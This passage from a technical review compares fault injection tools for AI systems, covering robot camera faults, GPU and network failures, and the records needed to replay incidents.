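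In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T, two models that control robot arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. The researchers made one camera's image go black or freeze, as might happen if something covered the lens or the connection failed.

The table shows results for π0.5 when the fault began at the start of the task. The simulated figures come from 150 runs per condition and the real ones from ten. The real runs used a different robot arm, whose task was to put a block in a bowl.

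| Camera fault | Success in simulation | Simulated runs that moved other objects | Simulated runs with lasting high force | Success on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 9 of 10 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 5 of 10 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 0 of 10 |

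Freezing the camera image was more dangerous than blacking it out in simulation, although both made most tasks fail. With a frozen wrist camera, the robot's commands stayed almost normal for the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, they were almost unrelated to the normal ones because the image no longer showed where the arm was. Timing also mattered, as it did for DriveFI. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, the success rate was 69.3% instead of zero.

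As in simulation, losing the wrist camera hurt the real robot's performance more than losing the scene camera. But when the scene camera's image was black, the real robot succeeded in nine of ten trials, while the simulated one succeeded in fewer than a quarter. Ten trials are few, but the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate runs from about 60% to 98%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The different arm and task may explain it. The real robot also didn't consistently show the increase in extreme joint positions that freezing caused in simulation. Two of the nine successful trials were still unsafe because the robot touched something it shouldn't have.

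The researchers replaced the images from working cameras, so these trials tested a real arm's response to an artificial fault. A failing camera might flicker, lose part of the picture, send old frames mixed with new ones or shift on its mount. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that modest changes in camera viewpoint or the robot's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%, so a camera that still produces a clear picture can do nearly as much harm as one that has gone black.

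## Which recorded failures the tools can reproduce

Together, fault injection tools can produce some version of most kinds of failure recorded in AI systems, but for many kinds they reproduce only a symptom. Yu and colleagues matched tools with recorded failures in their 2024 survey, and their tables add up to 36 covered types out of 57, though several of those entries are doubtful. Newer tools have filled some of the gaps, especially for GPUs and the networks between them. There still seem to be no tools that inject API misuse, mismatched software versions or configuration mistakes specific to AI.

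### The 2024 count

The survey covers work from 2001 to 2024. For each of its six layers, Yu and colleagues listed the recorded types of failure and ticked the tools that could simulate each one. A type counts as covered if they ticked at least one tool for it.

| Layer | Types covered | Types without a tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service | 7 of 9 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
| Model | 10 of 10 | None |
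| Framework | 2 of 6 | API misuse, wrong configuration, slow performance, code errors |
| GPU toolkit | 6 of 11 | Faults in NCCL and NVLink, use of freed GPU memory, failed attempts to free memory, wrong or missing toolkit versions |
| Platform | 5 of 11 | Misconfiguration, wrong access rights, memory leaks, outdated libraries, competition for a GPU, overload |
| Hardware | 6 of 10 | GPU out of memory, GPU disconnected from its server, InfiniBand and Ethernet faults |

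These fractions depend on how finely the survey divides the failures. For frameworks, Yu and colleagues describe 16 types but merge them into six for the comparison with tools. For platforms, they split competition for resources into GPU and non-GPU rows. If they had used a single row and marked it as reproducible, the platform score would have been 5 of 10.

The fractions also don't reflect how common each failure is. Yu and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning jobs in which running out of GPU memory caused 65% of the failures specific to deep learning. They count it as one of 57 types, and no tool covered it. Other common faults are covered. *TensorMutation* (2026) cites a collection of faulty training programs in which five kinds of mistake, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function, made up 73.55% of the recorded faults, and DeepCrime has operators for all five.

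### What a tick means

All eight tools in the comparison have the framework layer's two ticks, for "algorithm faults" and "data faults". Most of these tools flip bits or overwrite numbers. But Yu and colleagues define an algorithm fault as a wrong or inefficient implementation of an algorithm. A random bit flip reproduces neither a wrong implementation, which fails whenever certain inputs reach it, nor an inefficient one, which gives the right answer slowly.

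The tick for data faults is no better justified. The survey's examples of these faults are inputs of the wrong shape or type and a crash in the program that loads the data. Flipping a bit changes a number in an array but not the array's shape. One of the eight tools, MindFI, also injects faults at the data and software levels, so its ticks may be justified. Without MindFI, the number of fault types covered in the framework layer would fall from two to zero.

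In the GPU toolkit layer, three of the four tools are fuzzers, which generate many unusual programs or inputs to find existing bugs. CUDAsmith, for example, generates GPU programs to expose compiler bugs. Fuzzing doesn't put a fault into a system, so it can't show how the system would handle one. The fourth tool, FastFIT, flips a bit in one setting of a call to MPI, a library for passing messages between processes. That could plausibly cause an MPI failure or an access outside a memory buffer. FastFIT also has ticks for mismatched software and for GPU threads that miss a synchronization point, but neither is an obvious result of such a flip. Leaving out the fuzzers and these two ticks would reduce the toolkit score from 6 of 11 to 2.

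Some empty table cells are also wrong. For example, the platform table lists no tool for overload, although the survey describes ChaosBlade as able to use up a system's resources.

Even a correct tick doesn't show that a simulated failure closely matches the real one. The model layer has a perfect score, but Ahmed and colleagues found only a modest overlap between the failures caused by typical mutants and those caused by real bugs. Yu and colleagues also warn that simulated GPU faults may not represent the physical processes behind real ones.

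The more recent *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in applications that combine several AI components, such as a document search, a language model and outside tools. It sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes and covered all of them by design, with one injection scenario for each. All the scenarios ran on a single test system with six components. Each ran the same number of times, although the most common mode caused 10.7% of the real incidents and some others caused less than 4%.

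In that most common mode, a search index no longer matches the model that encodes users' queries. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new embedding model (a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings), while queries still went through the old one. For nine days, the search returned irrelevant documents and the application gave fluent answers based on them. Nothing crashed, because both models produce lists of 1,536 numbers by default. Paul and Nandy imitate this failure by silently swapping the embedding model. A replacement that produces lists of a different length would normally cause an immediate error, so it would not reproduce what happened at the company.

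### Gaps that newer tools have filled

Running out of GPU memory is now easy to reproduce. Cui, Tian and colleagues built GF-Bench, described in *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters* (2026), which keeps allocating arrays on a chosen GPU at a chosen step until an allocation fails. The failure is real, but its cause is artificial, and the test uses a simple stand-in for training on two GPUs. A job with a slow memory leak would show warning signs that this test lacks.

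GF-Bench also simulates slow GPUs by adding a fixed delay before every data exchange. Real slowdowns are often less regular. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study in which slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs. The main causes in that study were unevenly divided work and pauses for memory clean-up, and hardware faults contributed less.

Researchers can now also reproduce competition for a GPU and network card failures. Deng and colleagues ran extra calculations on GPUs that were already training a model, and shut down a network card, but these were one-off experiments and they didn't publish a reusable injector. *R2CC* (2025) also made network cards fail during training, which crashes ordinary NCCL, and simulated ten failures at once in a cluster of 512 GPUs. The network card tests cover much of what the survey calls InfiniBand and Ethernet faults, since its main example of both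 is a port going down.

NVIDIA's *Fault Tolerance Testing* describes a tool that simulates a GPU losing its connection, but the GPU stays connected throughout the test. The tool is built for Dynamo, the company's software for running language models as a service. It can simulate eight of the NVIDIA driver's XID error codes, including 79, which the driver reports when a GPU has dropped out. It writes a fake message to the operating system's log, which should trigger NVSentinel, a program that takes faulty machines out of service. NVSentinel also has a demonstration that runs on a computer without a GPU, so a team could claim to have tested GPU failures without using a GPU. NVIDIA's guide incorrectly calls XID 79 a memory page fault.

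Oliver (2025) said in *Chaos Engineering GPU Clusters* that few tools were readily available for testing GPU clusters, compared with ordinary clusters.

Several tools now inject configuration mistakes, but into ordinary cloud applications. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that repair such applications. In one scenario, a service has the wrong network port, and the agent has to find and correct it. This is closer to a real mistake than a chaos tool's blocked connection, which can be repaired only by switching off the tool. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) introduces faults by changing code, settings and dependencies (the other software that a program needs). *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checks that the cluster hasn't already repaired the fault before the test begins.

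Clark and colleagues also combine faults, which Yu and colleagues had called for. Most other tools inject one fault at a time. *LLM-PRISM*, for example, assumes a single defect per training run because several are unlikely at realistic fault rates. That assumption is reasonable for chip defects but less so for whole applications. In 34% of the incidents Paul and Nandy studied, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through others. Testers who replace those other components with simple stand-ins will miss this.

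### Gaps that remain

No published injector appears to reproduce the following faults in AI software:

- Configuration mistakes specific to AI. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) describes one in which the software could not split a model across GPUs under certain settings. A wrong network port is a poor substitute, because it usually breaks the connection outright.
- Mismatched versions. PyTorch may refuse to run, for example, because the GPU driver is too old for it. An engineer can install the wrong version by hand, but that tests one combination out of thousands.
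- API misuse. Paul and Nandy cite a study of 998 bug reports from two agent frameworks, CrewAI and LangChain, in which API misuse and out-of-date documentation were the main problems. This may be the easiest gap to fill. De Rosa and colleagues describe existing tools for ordinary code that leave out calls or pass wrong parameters.
- Memory leaks in the programs that run models. *GhostServe* (2026) cites a Microsoft study of 156 severe incidents, about 60% of which began in these programs, with leaks among the causes. Scheinert and colleagues imitated a leak by using up a machine's ordinary memory, which leaves the GPU's memory alone.
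- Bugs inside NCCL and physical faults in NVLink. Deng and colleagues added pauses to NCCL, which imitate a slow library but not one that mixes up messages. A fake XID code can announce an NVLink error without disturbing the link.
- Start-up faults in tool servers. Owotogbe and colleagues list 27 kinds of fault in MCP servers, including a missing message during start-up. MCP-Injector disturbs only tool calls, which come later.

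### The cases side by side

The table compares the main tools and methods on where they inject faults, what they miss, what they cost and how well researchers have checked their realism.

| Tool or method | Where the fault enters | What it cannot reach | Cost | Evidence of realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCrime | Training data or program | Array-dimension mistakes and most other crashes | Nearly six hours per mutant | Design based on known bugs; comparison with 86 real bugs |
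| MCP-Injector | Replies from an agent's tools | Faults inside the model; partial replies | Repeated agent runs | Mix taken from 13,824 reported failures |
| LLMFI | Weights and layer outputs | Memory addresses and control circuits | 10% to 15% more running time | Mostly precedent |
| NVBitFI | Results of GPU instructions | Schedulers and the link to the computer | Repeated runs on a real GPU | Neutron beam tests on older chips |
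| Gate-level simulation | Logic gates | Whole AI models | Over three million simulator hours in one study | Errors calculated from the circuit; defects assumed |
| *LLM-PRISM* | Numbers inside a training run | The rarest defects | One training run on 16 GPUs per fault | Circuit simulation; rough agreement with defective machines |
| Chaos Mesh | Operating system and ordinary network | RDMA traffic, NVLink and GPU circuits | Minutes on a test cluster | Real crashes and delays, but few of the causes in Meta's records |
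| DCGM error injection | Monitoring data | The GPU itself | Almost none | Only the alarm is realistic |
| Synthetic weather | Camera images | The sensor and the vehicle | One extra test per condition | Good agreement with real snow, poor with real fog |

The entries in the last column differ in strength as evidence. When researchers design operators from known bugs, or take the mix of faults from bug reports, they base the injected faults on real ones but don't test whether systems respond to both in the same way. Comparisons with real bugs, neutron beam experiments and defective machines do test this, and each showed a clear mismatch. Circuit simulation provides evidence of intermediate strength, because the researcher calculates the errors but has to assume the defect.

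Using more computation doesn't guarantee realism. Gate-level simulation needs by far the most computation of any method in the table, yet its stuck-at faults still cause errors much more often than many real defects do.

### Repeating a type of failure and replaying an incident

A tool reproduces a type of failure if it causes any failure of that kind, such as making any GPU run out of memory. Replaying an incident requires making the same system fail again in the same way and for the same reason. Engineers need a replay to confirm what caused a past failure or to check that a fix would have prevented it.

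*SRE-Marathon* always injects the same sequence of faults when given the same random seed, and *FailBench* kills training processes on a fixed schedule. This repeatability makes comparisons between systems fairer, but it doesn't replay a recorded incident, because the faults come from the tool's list. Repetition can also fail, as it does with MCP-Injector when an agent makes different tool calls from one run to the next.

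AgentCheck, by Mazumder and Lia, comes closer to replaying an incident because it plays back recorded tool replies. But new calls still go to the live tools, so if the incident involved last month's share prices, those calls will return today's prices.

Software bugs are often easier to replay, because public repositories keep the old code. *KVGuard* (2026) presents a checker for memory errors in the KV cache, based on 29 past bugs in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. The corrupted output from such a bug may appear many requests after the original error, so a replay needs the earlier requests in the right order as well as the old code.

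Load and timing can matter just as much. Clark and colleagues built a scenario where a hotel-booking application gives each connection only 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests per second, a brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out and retry together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. Under light load, the same shortage would probably cause no noticeable problem.

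To replay an incident, engineers therefore need records of:

- the exact versions of the code, model, drivers and settings
- the inputs in order, with random seeds or the model's actual outputs
- every reply from an outside service
- the state of the system beforehand, including its load and the contents of its memory
- the fault's location, start, duration and immediate effect
- the time of each event, on clocks that agree across machines

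Existing records often lack the detail needed to reproduce a failure. The traces from llmmas-otel, the tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues, identify each agent, message, tool and model, but they hold only a short preview of each message's text and a hash, which is a fingerprint calculated from the text. The hash can confirm that a replayed message matches the original, but nobody can recover the message from it. Recording messages separately is optional.

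In tests by Cui and colleagues, NCCL's logs had no timestamps, so they did not show the order of events across GPUs. Shortening the logs with a standard parser removed more information, including the GPU numbers, which the parser replaced with placeholders. A language model that read the shortened logs missed all 30 out-of-memory runs. With the original logs, it found 29 of them, at about nine times the cost.

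Storage is another limit. Deng and colleagues report that tracing a job on 10,000 GPUs produces about 3 terabytes a day, which ByteDance keeps for one day. That is long enough for a job that stops, since engineers took an average of 12 minutes to notice a crash in the incidents that Paul and Nandy collected. But they took an average of 4.2 days to notice a silent failure, by which time a one-day record would usually be gone.

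An incident report can also be wrong. In one incident Paul and Nandy describe, a threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs, then failed an exact equality test, and 23% of results were lost. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can't distinguish those two values, so a replay based on this description wouldn't reproduce the failure. The real cause must have involved something else, perhaps a conversion to a less precise format.

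Injected faults don't have this problem, because their cause is known. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) records the fault's type, its location and the affected step in a separate file, which researchers use to check a diagnosis. After a real incident, engineers have to look for this information.

Hardware incidents are the hardest to replay. Software can write the same wrong numbers into a model again, but only if someone recorded them, which is unlikely when the corruption was silent. Otherwise engineers need the defective chip, and some defective GPUs fail too rarely for engineers to reproduce an error on demand.
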